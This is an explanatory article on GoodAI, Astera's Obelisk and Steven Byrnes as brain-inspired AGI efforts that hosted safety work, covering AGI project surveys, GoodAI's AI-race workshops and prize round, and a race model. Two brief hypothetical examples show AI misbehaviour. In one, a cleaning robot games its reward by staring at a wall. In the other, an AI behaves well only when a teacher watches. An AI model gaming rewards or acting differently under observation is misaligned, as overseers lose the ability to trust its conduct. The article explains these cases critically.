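# Brain-inspired AGI projects that hosted alignment research: GoodAI, Astera's Obelisk and Steven Byrnes

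## Which brain-inspired AGI projects have hosted alignment research, and how rare is it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Several organisations have tried to build one by borrowing ideas from the brain, and a few of them also paid people to work out how to make such a system safe. The two main cases are GoodAI, a Prague company led by the computer-game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, and the Astera Institute, a Californian nonprofit that ran an AGI lab called Obelisk while employing the safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

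### The terms

Brain-inspired AI is AI whose design borrows from neuroscience. It ranges from ordinary software built around one general idea, such as learning from reward, to attempts to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. "Brain-like AGI" is Byrnes's narrower term for AGI that uses the same main principles of learning and thinking as the human brain. Byrnes explains in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* that its builders might reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms or reinvent similar ones without copying it. In both cases, he wants to know how people could use the result safely.

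Part of the difficulty is the reward function, the rule a learning system uses to score how good or bad each outcome was. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. Its designers want a clean floor, but the robot can collect just as many points by parking in front of a blank wall. A good learning algorithm will probably discover this, because staring at a wall takes less effort than mopping. This can happen without any malfunction, because the designers wrote a rule that rewards something other than what they wanted.

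Alignment research is work on making an AI system try to do what its designers intend. For the robot, that would mean finding a reward, or some other way of training, under which the robot gains nothing by going to the wall. Capabilities research makes the robot able to do more, such as see better or learn faster, whatever the effect on safety. A faster learner with the same faulty reward gets to the wall sooner, so progress in capabilities need not bring progress in alignment. AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, governance (such as who may sell the robot) and security (such as how to stop someone from stealing its software).

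### Three ways to host safety work

"Hosting" here means employing, funding or organising alignment or safety work in the same organisation that builds general AI. Byrnes began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019. From March 2021 to August 2022 he lived on a grant from Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, and during that time he published the first version of his main work, a fifteen-part series on brain-like AGI safety. None of this work counts as hosted, since neither funder was building an AGI, but his later job at Astera on the same subject does.

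GoodAI had an in-house safety team. *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) lists it as one of four working groups, alongside two research groups and the software engineers. The company had 30 researchers at the time.

Astera funded both Obelisk's AGI research and Byrnes's safety research but kept them separate. In May 2025, Astera's *AGI Program* page described Obelisk as a research team with a "neuroscience-informed" approach, led by Astera's founder, Jed McCaleb, and an engineering head, Gary Miguel. The page did not list Byrnes among the leaders. In September 2025, his own website listed Astera as his workplace and AGI safety as his subject.

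The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a nonprofit in Tokyo under Hiroshi Yamakawa, seems to have had the same people work on both brain-inspired AGI and its safety. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) quote WBAI's view that building the first AGI "in a form similar to us" would be relatively safe, and they infer that WBAI pursued a brain-based design partly for that reason. On this view, the choice of architecture is itself a safety measure. Their entry on WBAI names no separate safety staff, so the claim that the same people did both is an inference, not something WBAI has stated.

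| Organisation | Form of hosting | Evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI, Prague | Safety team inside the lab | Rosa lists an AI Safety team among four working groups | August 2016 |
| GoodAI, Prague | Safety team inside the lab | Fitzgerald and colleagues record a dedicated team under Marek Havrda | 2020 |
| WBAI, Tokyo | Same people doing both (inferred) | Fitzgerald and colleagues quote its safety argument for a human-like design | 2020 |
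| Astera Institute, California | Separate researcher under the same funder | Astera describes Obelisk; Byrnes gives Astera as his workplace | May and September 2025 |

One would expect these arrangements to work differently. An alignment team inside the lab can follow the design as it changes, but it answers to the person who wants the design finished. A researcher who shares only a funder with the builders is freer to call the project a bad idea but has fewer chances to change it. When the builders are also the safety researchers, no advice is lost between two groups, but nobody is specifically responsible for raising objections.

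### What the surveys counted

Whether three organisations is a small number depends on how many could have hosted alignment research. Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, partly answer this. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) is the first. Seth Baum, GCRI's director, tried to list every AGI project then running and to record, among other things, where each stood on safety. According to GCRI's summary, he went through eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, and also used keyword searches and what he already knew. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them not active on safety.

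Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey with a broader search and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Of these, 33 had been on the old list and 39 were new to it, but 24 of the new ones had already been running in 2017 and Baum had missed them. They revised the 2017 count to 70 or more, so the higher total is not evidence of rapid growth. They attribute most of the additions to new sources, with 14 coming from Crunchbase, a database of companies, 11 from the code-sharing site GitHub, and one from a reader of the first survey. Rosa was among the readers who suggested projects, and he commented on a draft, so at least one host had a small influence on the count.

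They also defined projects broadly. A single visible update between 2018 and 2020, even a blog post, was enough for inclusion, so a group that disbanded in 2019 could still be on the list. Their definition of AGI required generality but not great capability. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest looked like one person's hobby, so a large share of the projects without safety work may have had hardly anyone to do it.

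Fitzgerald and colleagues classified each project's approach to safety based on what it had published. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety issues, "moderate" projects acknowledged the issues without any dedicated effort, and "dismissive" projects argued that the concerns were mistaken. Projects were "unspecified" if the researchers could not find enough to judge. They classified the 2017 projects the same way, so the years can be compared.

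| Position on safety | 2017, the original 45 projects | 2017, with projects found later | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

A quarter of AGI projects qualified as active on safety in 2020, and slightly under a quarter did in 2017 on the fuller list, so active safety work was not rare. Counting active and moderate projects together, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects engaged with safety, a higher share than the 5 of 13 purely academic ones.

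The label "active" covers much more than alignment research. Vicarious, a robotics-minded AGI company in San Francisco, received it because it discussed safety at length on its website and promised "high standards of industrial safety". Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American firm, received it for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Projects that worked on safety but rejected the usual worries also counted as active. Susaro, for instance, claimed an unprecedented degree of built-in safety, while its leader Richard Loosemore called a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. GoodAI's entry describes a dedicated team with a named head, which is much more substantial than any of these.

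Fitzgerald and colleagues rate Leabra's safety work inconsistently. Leabra is a model of human cognition from Randall O'Reilly's laboratory at the University of California, Davis, and it follows the biology of the brain closely. Its claim to safety work rests on a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas" for making brain-based AGI safer. In the introduction to their project list, Fitzgerald and colleagues write that this paper should have made Leabra "moderate", but they code it as "active" in its entry. One paper of initial ideas could reasonably support either rating, which suggests treating the figure of 18 as approximate.

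Among projects that draw on the brain, safety work looks scarcer. The survey labels GoodAI, WBAI and Leabra as active on safety. It found no position on AGI safety for Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, the China Brain Project or the Russian company True Brain Computing. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both Swiss-based brain simulation efforts, were among the four largest projects surveyed. Cerenaut, an Australian project that draws on computational neuroscience, was a formal partner of WBAI but dismissed the fear of runaway AI. One of its blog posts argued that groups campaigning about AI risk may do more harm than good by distracting people from present damage.

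If hosting requires people whose job includes safety, inside an organisation building brain-inspired AGI, then GoodAI is a clear case from the 2020 survey and WBAI a probable one. Leabra fits only loosely. Neither Astera nor Obelisk is among the survey's 72 projects, so Astera has to be added from another source. That makes two or three clear cases. There could well be others, because Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, used only public information, and regard their total as a lower bound. They would have classed a lab that did safety work privately as "unspecified".

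These figures are also out of date. The 2020 survey collected its data mostly between June and September of that year, and it left out projects based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless the developers said outright that they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning projects with that stated aim are now the centre of the field. *New Survey*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as leading companies with AGI as their stated goal, and Anthropic does not appear on the 2020 list. A quarter is a fair estimate for 2020, when most projects were small, but a poor guide to the proportion today.

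### DeepMind and Numenta

Whether hosting alignment research is rare among brain-inspired AGI projects depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as one. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training, co-founded it in 2010 partly on the idea that the brain could guide AI research. It has a large safety team, and Fitzgerald and colleagues coded it as active for its joint work with OpenAI on long-term safety. If founding ideas are enough to make a project brain-inspired, then one of the world's biggest AGI developers has hosted alignment research for years. Hosting is limited to a few small organisations only under a stricter test, based on how closely the systems themselves follow the brain.

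Numenta, Palm Computing founder Jeff Hawkins's company, easily passes the stricter test, since it builds its software on a theory of the human neocortex and calls neuroscience the fastest path to general intelligence. Yet Fitzgerald and colleagues coded it as dismissive because Hawkins said in 2015 that he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Astera made a similar bet on neuroscience, but by May 2025 it was telling readers that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others, and that finding out whether a brain-like design is one of the safer ones could be very valuable.

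## How did GoodAI fit safety into a plan to build general AI quickly?

Marek Rosa started GoodAI in January 2014 as a research team inside Keen Software House, his game studio in Prague. The studio's game Space Engineers had earned enough for him to put $10 million of his own money into the research. By April 2015 the team had 15 computer scientists and engineers. That month, Rosa (2015) announced the project in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* and estimated that human-level intelligence was ten or more years away.

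He expected progress to be very fast after that point, because a computer as clever as a smart human could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same. "In a very short period of time" the result might be a million times more capable than a person. He thought it could then cure diseases, gather clean energy and invent whatever else people needed. In July 2015 he made the team a separate company. *Announcing GoodAI* (Rosa, 2015) said he wanted to reach general AI "as fast as possible" because of the good it would do. By August 2016 that phrase was in GoodAI's mission statement.

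Marek Rosa was in a hurry because of the benefits he expected from general AI, not because an outside investor was pushing him. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), he said he had enough money to do basic research without needing a product in the next year or two.

In the April 2015 post's only sentence on danger, Rosa wrote that there were some risks and that people should address them carefully "when the time comes". This fits badly with his forecast that an AI could go from human level to a million times beyond it in a very short period, because that may leave little time for safety work once the risks are obvious.

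A reader raised a similar worry under the post. Another reader replied that a true AI would see that being nice to humans was the easiest way to reach its goals, and that in the worst case programmers could hard-code it to enjoy helping. Rosa answered that these were "exactly my words". The first reader then asked about a machine that follows its programming too far, for example by locking people up to keep them safe. Such a machine could do harm without any ill will, which is the cleaning robot's problem on a larger scale.

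### An artificial brain

Rosa's design borrowed from the brain only loosely. His "artificial brain" would take in data from sensors, send commands to motors and receive a positive or negative reward. It would look for patterns over time, predict what was about to happen, and build a layered model of the world and its own body. It would choose the behaviour most likely to bring reward. Like a child, it would begin with a few reflexes and learn the rest. Rosa was willing to use specialised parts for jobs such as recognising images, because his engineers did not have millions of years, as evolution did.

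The first tool for building these brains was Brain Simulator, which GoodAI released free in July 2015. It is a visual editor in which a user picks ready-made modules, such as working memory or prediction, and connects them. By then GoodAI had one agent that learned the bat-and-ball game Pong from screen pixels and a reward signal, and another that could carry out a series of actions in a maze game to earn a reward at the end.

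In 2016 the company moved on to "growing topologies". A neural network's topology is its pattern of connections, which designers usually fix before training. Training then changes only the strength of each connection. GoodAI wanted networks whose topology could also change during learning, so that a new skill could build on old ones. It wrote a second program, Arnold Simulator, to run large networks of this kind.

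A later paper, *ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2019), described a deliberately simple system that learns a model of the world without labelled examples, learns what its own actions do, and plans at several levels of detail. Researchers can watch what it learns at each level, which would help anyone checking such a system for unwanted behaviour, whether or not safety was the reason for the design.

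Badger, which GoodAI presented in *BADGER* (2019), is an agent made up of many small "experts". They all follow the same policy (the rule that turns what an expert receives into what it does), but each has its own memory. The agent is supposed to learn through the messages they exchange. *BADGER* ends with a list of things the researchers still had to show, including that the experts solve tasks together and that the approach could lead to human-level AGI. The list also includes evidence of recursive self-improvement (an AI making itself better at improving itself) and of "intrinsic motivation". It does not include safety or control, although the researchers did not claim that it was complete. In May 2020 GoodAI was still trying to work out why Badger was so hard to train.

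### What the safety team was for

In his August 2016 review, Rosa described what each of GoodAI's four working groups did. The Brain group built the growing networks and the hard-coded skills. The School group decided what the AI should learn and designed its lessons, while the software engineers wrote Arnold Simulator. The AI Safety team had several tasks:

- study a safe path forward for GoodAI's own technology
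- reduce threats to the GoodAI team and to humankind
- create an alliance of researchers committed to developing AI safely
- write a "futuristic roadmap", describing the long-term future GoodAI wanted and the steps towards it.

Only the first of these is clearly about the AI that the other groups were building. The roadmap was to cover freedom, politics, the economy and ethics. Rosa told AI Business that the roadmap was meant to build trust among AI researchers.

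GoodAI's technical plan had put off alignment. In *GoodAI*, a December preview of the company's research roadmap, Rosa (2015) listed what the first version of the AI should be able to do, such as learning new things without forgetting old ones. He left "goal alignment (safety, ethics)" to future roadmaps, along with language, reasoning and curiosity.

One argument for this order is that nobody can test whether an AI shares human ethics while it still struggles to learn two simple games in a row. But GoodAI's agents had goals from the start, since the Pong player already pursued a reward. Treating alignment as one more ability also misses part of the problem, because an AI could understand human ethics and have no motivation to act on it.

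Rosa (2016) announced the release of GoodAI's full roadmap in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*. He named gradual learning, recursive self-improvement and a planned curriculum as its main building principles. He mentioned AI safety among the fields that had inspired the work, but not as one of these principles.

GoodAI's published safety work was mostly about competition between AI developers. GoodAI's *Proposals* lists three publications from the AI Roadmap Institute, an offshoot that compared plans for reaching AGI, and two of them concern the AI race. One is a workshop report by Rosa, Olga Afanasjeva and Will Millership, whom GoodAI lists as its chief executive, chief operating officer and PR manager. The other, GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), follows an imaginary company through three possible futures. Of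 the listed publications, it comes closest to the promised futuristic roadmap. The safety team seems to have published no technical paper on how to make a growing network or a Badger agent safe.

The latest dated source that mentions the safety team is the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which lists Marek Havrda as the team's head. GoodAI's undated staff list for the institute gives his job as strategy adviser. The company's 2025 and 2026 posts about its drones do not mention a safety team, and it is unclear when the team stopped work.

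### The School for AI

Safety came closest to GoodAI's technical work in the School for AI, its plan for teaching a general AI. According to GoodAI's *School for AI*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers hard-code some skills, so that the AI is "born" with them.
2. The School group designs a curriculum, a set of learning tasks that starts with the most basic rules of a simulated toy world and gets harder. The world is visual and has simplified physics.
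3. The AI works through the tasks. Its teachers use the results to improve both the curriculum and the inborn skills.
4. The AI reaches a "target state" in which it can go on learning by itself.

GoodAI made early language learning a priority to save development time, because it found that explaining tasks to the AI without a shared language was slow and difficult.

GoodAI's reasons for the School were mostly about efficiency. The company defined a good curriculum as one that minimizes the time the AI needs to reach the target state, the work of writing the curriculum, and the number of hard-coded skills. It believed that good teaching could bring faster breakthroughs than better algorithms alone.

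Rosa gave the one safety reason for a curriculum in the August 2016 review. Without one, he wrote, the AI would waste time exploring areas that evolution and society had already explored, or that people knew to be "not useful or perhaps dangerous". Even here his main complaint is wasted time, but the safety argument has some force. A student who follows planned chemistry lessons has less reason to mix chemicals at random, and an AI that makes its early mistakes in a toy world cannot hurt anyone there.

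Still, a curriculum shapes what a learner knows and can do, which is different from its goals. The School could teach the cleaning robot all about dirt, mops and walls without fixing its faulty reward. The protection is also temporary, because the teachers stop choosing the tasks once the AI reaches the target state, which is when it is most capable. Even before then, they can only steer it away from dangers they already know about.

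Rosa proposed teaching AI values as well as skills. In a 2017 interview with the technology magazine Red Herring, he said the missing piece was an AI that could learn and keep the values people taught it. It would need gradual learning, the ability to pick up new things without losing old ones. Gradual learning was GoodAI's main research problem, so if he was right, that problem was also a safety problem.

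This is partly convincing, because an AI that forgets old lessons whenever it learns something new cannot be relied on to keep its values. But a good memory would also preserve bad lessons. An AI rewarded for behaving well in class may learn to behave well only when a teacher is watching, and gradual learning would do nothing to correct that.

### Getting there first

Rosa made his clearest argument for combining speed with safety in the same interview. General AI "will have the values of its creator", he told Red Herring, so it matters that well-meaning developers succeed before "some villain" does. He thought the best thing they could do was work hard on both algorithms and safety, and not delay without a reason.

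Whether a good team should hurry depends on whether an AI takes on its creator's values. If it does, the main question is who builds it, and a good team should move fast. Otherwise, a good team could win the race and still build a machine with the wrong goals, and hurrying would leave less time to notice. Alignment research exists because many people think this outcome is likely. Rosa did not rely entirely on an AI taking on its creator's values. He also said that nobody should deploy a powerful AI without properly testing its safety and values, and that competition might tempt people to skip that testing. He did not say what the tests would be or what result would make GoodAI stop.

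GoodAI's own report on the AI race further weakens the argument. After a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that a race could develop whatever the developers' motives. One of their examples was developers who want to build transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost word for word GoodAI's mission. They warned that developers in such a race might neglect safety, and by their own description GoodAI could be one of those developers.

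In the same report they said that "at the moment people present a greater risk than AI itself". They added that scaremongering in the media could only damage the discussion, and worried that it might lead to too much regulation. This view was reasonable in 2017, when AI systems could do little without someone directing them. But they made the claim only about that moment, and left whether people or AI are the bigger danger on a list for further discussion. The view may explain why GoodAI's published safety work dealt with companies and governments and had little to do with reward functions.

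Military AI was one case where the danger clearly came from people. A week after the heads of 116 companies wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, Rosa told Red Herring that the letter was a good starting point. He warned that people could fit cheap, intelligent drones with explosives, produce them in millions and send them out to find and destroy targets on their own. He also worried about people turning ordinary machines into weapons, for example by reprogramming a driverless car.

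### Games and drones

According to Bromová's *Marek Rosa* (2022), Rosa still thought in November 2022 that general AI was possible and desirable, and he was running an international fund for researchers working on it. But GoodAI's own projects were moving towards large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The projects included long-term memory for these models, characters for computer games, and drones.

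The plan to use games dated back to at least 2015, when Rosa wanted players to train AI peasants with rewards and punishments. Millions of people would then have been teaching GoodAI's technology. Ten years later, according to the biography on his blog, he is working on a project called AI People and on autonomous agents that power game characters or swarms of drones.

The drone work goes back at least to June 2023, when Rosa (2023) wrote about software for controlling different kinds of drones and hoped it would "help democratize drone technology". In 2025, four GoodAI engineers spent four months on a more ambitious version called Prometheus and built two prototype drones that could fly indoors without a pilot. That November, Rosa (2025) announced in *Prometheus* that he was turning the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics.

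An LLM directs each drone but does not control its motors. It receives a goal and a written description of what the camera sees, and it answers with a command such as "take off" or "move to this point". A separate program on the drone carries out the command. This separation should prevent some crashes, but it does not protect against a harmful goal, because the program will fly the drone to a harmful destination just as safely as to any other. In November 2025 the LLM was still running in the cloud, and the aim was to run it on the drone.

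Prometheus is still a prototype. According to GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026), in April 2026 a drone flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again. Its operators directed it with a few mouse clicks. By June GoodAI had a second version and was looking for fire brigades, construction firms and security companies to test it (GoodAI, 2026).

GoodAI is open to military work. Its 2026 product page, *Prometheus*, describes the system as "dual-use by design". The company plans to start with rescue and industry, but it will consider defence uses that fit "European security and democratic values" and invites defence-focused investors to get in touch. *AI absolutně změní nejen herní byznys, ale i celou společnost*, a 2026 interview with Rosa in the Czech magazine Respekt, also reports that the developers do not rule out defence uses. Neither page names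 a military customer, and GoodAI was still looking for the drones' first users.

GoodAI's current safety commitments are mostly about accidents and reliability. On its product page, the company promises propeller guards, hard testing, and openness about failures. It also says that the drones fly themselves while a human stays in command and sets the goals and limits. But the page has no rule on whether the drones may carry weapons, and doesn't explain who would decide whether a military use was democratic enough. GoodAI's undated *Ethics & Policy* calls for proper impact assessment and governance as AI becomes more powerful, but doesn't commit the company to anything specific.

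Prometheus is an intelligent drone that GoodAI wants to make cheaply and fly in swarms. Unlike the weapon Rosa described in a 2017 interview, it carries no explosives, and its first jobs are meant to be civilian. But he warned in the same interview that people could turn harmless machines into weapons. GoodAI's reason for building the drone resembles his earlier argument about AGI. The company wrote in June 2026 that the technology "will exist" anyway, so what matters is who builds it and where.

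## What did GoodAI's AI-race challenge ask, and what did it produce?

In 2017 and 2018 GoodAI ran two workshops, a public prize competition and a scenario exercise on the AI race, in which developers compete to build powerful AI first and may neglect safety to gain speed. The work started from a short mathematical paper by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which GoodAI's staff cited in both workshop reports and the scenario exercise. It was all governance work, not technical alignment research.

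### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first AI. Each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.
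- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

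Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

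*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

For two teams with µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows the results for less enmity or more teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
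|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised by the effect of information. If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it drops precautions when its nearest rival is close behind. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the average gap between them and the leader's average safety level are both one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Teams that know only their own capability also take more risks than teams that know nothing, and the weak ones take the most. When teams know only their own capability, adding a team can sometimes make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. When they know nothing or can see every team's capability, adding a team always increases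 the danger.

The model is awkward for GoodAI because Marek Rosa added a team to the race by founding the company. His argument that well-meaning developers must succeed before "some villain" does is also a clear case of high enmity, which leads teams in the model to take fewer precautions. He could fairly reply that the model leaves out his reason for hurrying, since nobody in it benefits from AI arriving sooner.

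The model also assumes that any team taking every precaution is certain to succeed. This means alignment is already solved in the model, and teams only choose whether to spend time on it. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, ending the race would give researchers more time, but they would still have to work out how to do it.

### From avoiding the race to managing it

GoodAI organised its race work through its offshoot, the AI Roadmap Institute, which Rosa and his team founded. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) calls the institute independent, but its executive director, Jan Feyereisl, was a senior research scientist at GoodAI, and GoodAI lists mostly its own employees as the institute's staff. The people from outside GoodAI were advisers and collaborators.

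The first workshop took place at GoodAI's Prague office on 29 May 2017. Four of the six participants worked for GoodAI. One of the other two was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whom Armstrong and colleagues had thanked for discussing their model with them. The group asked how to keep AGI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner. They listed the people and organisations that might take part, and drew example roadmaps of how events could unfold.

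They mainly proposed building trust in small steps. Rival developers would begin by cooperating on something low-stakes, such as training researchers together, and new members could join an alliance gradually. The group also suggested starting with present-day problems, such as bias and the difficulty of seeing how an AI reaches its decisions. Two companies can work on these together even if one expects AGI in ten years and the other in a hundred.

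Citing the model's result about information, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that some forms of cooperation "might seem intuitive" and still make development less safe. They left the question for later, but it needed an answer because they also recommended open and transparent safety research in the same report. The warning and the recommendation are compatible if developers share their safety methods but not how close they are to AGI, a distinction that the report does not draw.

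The Tokyo workshop that October was larger and much less dominated by GoodAI, which sent two of the fourteen participants. The others included Hiroshi Yamakawa, who also led the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had attended the earlier workshop too.

In Tokyo the aim changed. Rosa and colleagues report the suggestion that avoiding the race was perhaps not desirable and that people should "manage or guide it" instead. Competition can help people focus and bring out the best solutions, while too much compromise can produce a result nobody wanted. They worked on the assumption that companies were then competing over narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race to AGI might begin in about 15 years.

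The participants also concluded that "it needs to be okay to come second". In Armstrong's model this means lowering enmity, and halving it eliminates the danger in the two-team example. But it is hard to make losing acceptable when the winner may gain enormous power. The workshop's open questions included how to get a winner to keep earlier agreements or share the benefits.

One idea was a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which developers write the rules as if somebody else will build AGI first, which would give them a selfish reason to protect the losers. But real developers have some idea of where they stand in the race, and the leader has the least reason to accept such rules.

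In *AI Race Avoidance*, Rosa (2017) announced a prize round of the same name for November. GoodAI postponed the round to January 2018 and renamed it "Solving the AI Race" because its aim had changed.

### The prize round

The competition was the second round of the General AI Challenge, which GoodAI had launched in February 2017 with a $5 million fund for prizes over several years. In the first round, which was technical, entrants built an AI agent that exchanged data with a test environment and received feedback. The judges tested for gradual learning, particularly whether old skills helped the agent learn new ones faster. Rosa (2017) reports in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people registered but the jury received only 13 entries. No agent completed all the test tasks, so the jury declared no winner and divided $7,000 among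 four finalists.

The race round opened on 18 January 2018 and closed on 18 May. GoodAI asked for ways to deal with the dangers that developers might neglect safety or break agreements to deploy sooner, and that a small group might keep the benefits of AI for itself. Entrants could submit a policy, a framework for analysis, a roadmap, or a better way to approach the problem, and had to include a summary of no more than two pages. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* reports 194 registrations from 41 countries, and 59 entries. A much larger share of registrants finished than in the technical round, which is unsurprising because writing an essay takes less work than building a learning agent.

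GoodAI's staff read all the entries and passed an anonymised shortlist to five judges. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names them as Rosa himself, Danit Gal of Keio University, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai. Gal had attended the Tokyo workshop, and Yampolskiy is on GoodAI's undated list of the AI Roadmap Institute's collaborators and advisers. The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria:

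- impact, or how much it could improve the chances of a good future for humanity
- feasibility, or how practical it would be to carry out
- acceptance, or how likely the developers and governments concerned would be to agree to it
- integrity, or how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage
- novelty.

These criteria suited GoodAI's stated purpose of searching for ideas but were less suited to finding out whether an idea would work. A pledge that every company would sign could score well on acceptance even if any company could break it in secret. GoodAI had earlier planned a second stage in which industry leaders would assess the ten best entries and award their own prize, which would have shown what some companies thought of the proposals. In the final competition, the five judges estimated acceptance themselves.

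They concluded that no entry was a complete, robust solution to all the dangers of a race. Rosa (2018) announced the results in *Solving the AI Race finalists* and wrote that the next round would probably use more concrete performance measures and test how robust the solutions were.

The prize money was small. Danaylov (2018), in *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, reported on the opening day that $15,000 was available, and GoodAI paid all of it, 0.3% of the $5 million fund. The two rounds together paid $22,000, less than 0.5% of the fund. The race round paid more than twice as much as the technical one, but this is weak evidence of GoodAI's priorities because the technical jury had withheld the main prize.

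GoodAI's *Round results* now gives a faulty list of winners. It has four top prizes of $3,000 and three second prizes of $2,000, which would add up to $18,000. David Klimek appears twice, the first time with a biography that belongs to David Denkenberger. Gordon Worley, one of the winners, copied out the original announcement the day after it appeared. The list in Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, has three prizes of each size and adds up correctly:

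| Prize | Winner | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | Reducing the problems of an AI race |
| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | A classification of worldwide safety solutions |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | Coordination between countries |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | A framework for managing AI risks |
| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | Self-regulation by AGI developers |
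| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | A guild for AI engineers |

Athimoolam's own work was the closest to GoodAI's. He was a freelancer designing a biologically inspired AGI, and he thought anyone trying to build one should start by learning neuroscience.

### Three of the winning proposals

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger write that most safety proposals are local solutions, meaning that they align or confine one particular AI but do not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. A global solution would make sure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They sort global solutions into four levels, which include a ban on the technology, a single superintelligent AI that prevents the creation of any others, and a network of many AIs that keep one another in check.

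Each of these would affect a race differently. A worldwide ban would end it if nobody cheated. The single AI could make it worse, because if the first superintelligence will block all others, teams have more reason to cut corners to avoid coming second and never building one. It would also be disastrous if that first AI had the wrong goals. A network needs several AIs of about equal strength, so it would fail if one developer pulled far ahead.

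The later journal version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, adds a scale of outcomes. It starts with "Last man", in which at least one human survives, perhaps in a kind of zoo. In another outcome, "Better now", civilisation survives in almost its present form. The scale is useful because people who agree that an AI should be "safe" may have different outcomes in mind.

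In his entry, *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), Aldana expects governments to eventually take control of advanced AI, with the United States and China in the lead. He asks when the two countries would keep to an agreement that sets safety standards and checks compliance. His answer depends on how each country ranks four outcomes, because different rankings produce different games.

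| Game | A country's ranking, best outcome first | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cheat alone; both comply; both cheat; comply alone | Both gain from the agreement, but each is tempted to cheat |
| Chicken | Cheat alone; both comply; comply alone; both cheat | Each wants to avoid a clash, and hopes the other will give way |
| Deadlock | Cheat alone; both cheat; both comply; comply alone | Neither wants the agreement |
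| Stag Hunt | Both comply; cheat alone; both cheat; comply alone | Each complies if it trusts the other to |

This is useful because a policy that works in one game can fail in another. In a Stag Hunt, reassurance may be enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the countries also need inspections and penalties, since even a country that trusts its rival does better by cheating. In Deadlock, inspections won't help until the countries change their minds about what they would gain from racing. GoodAI's workshops focused mostly on trust, which would be enough only if the AI race is a Stag Hunt.

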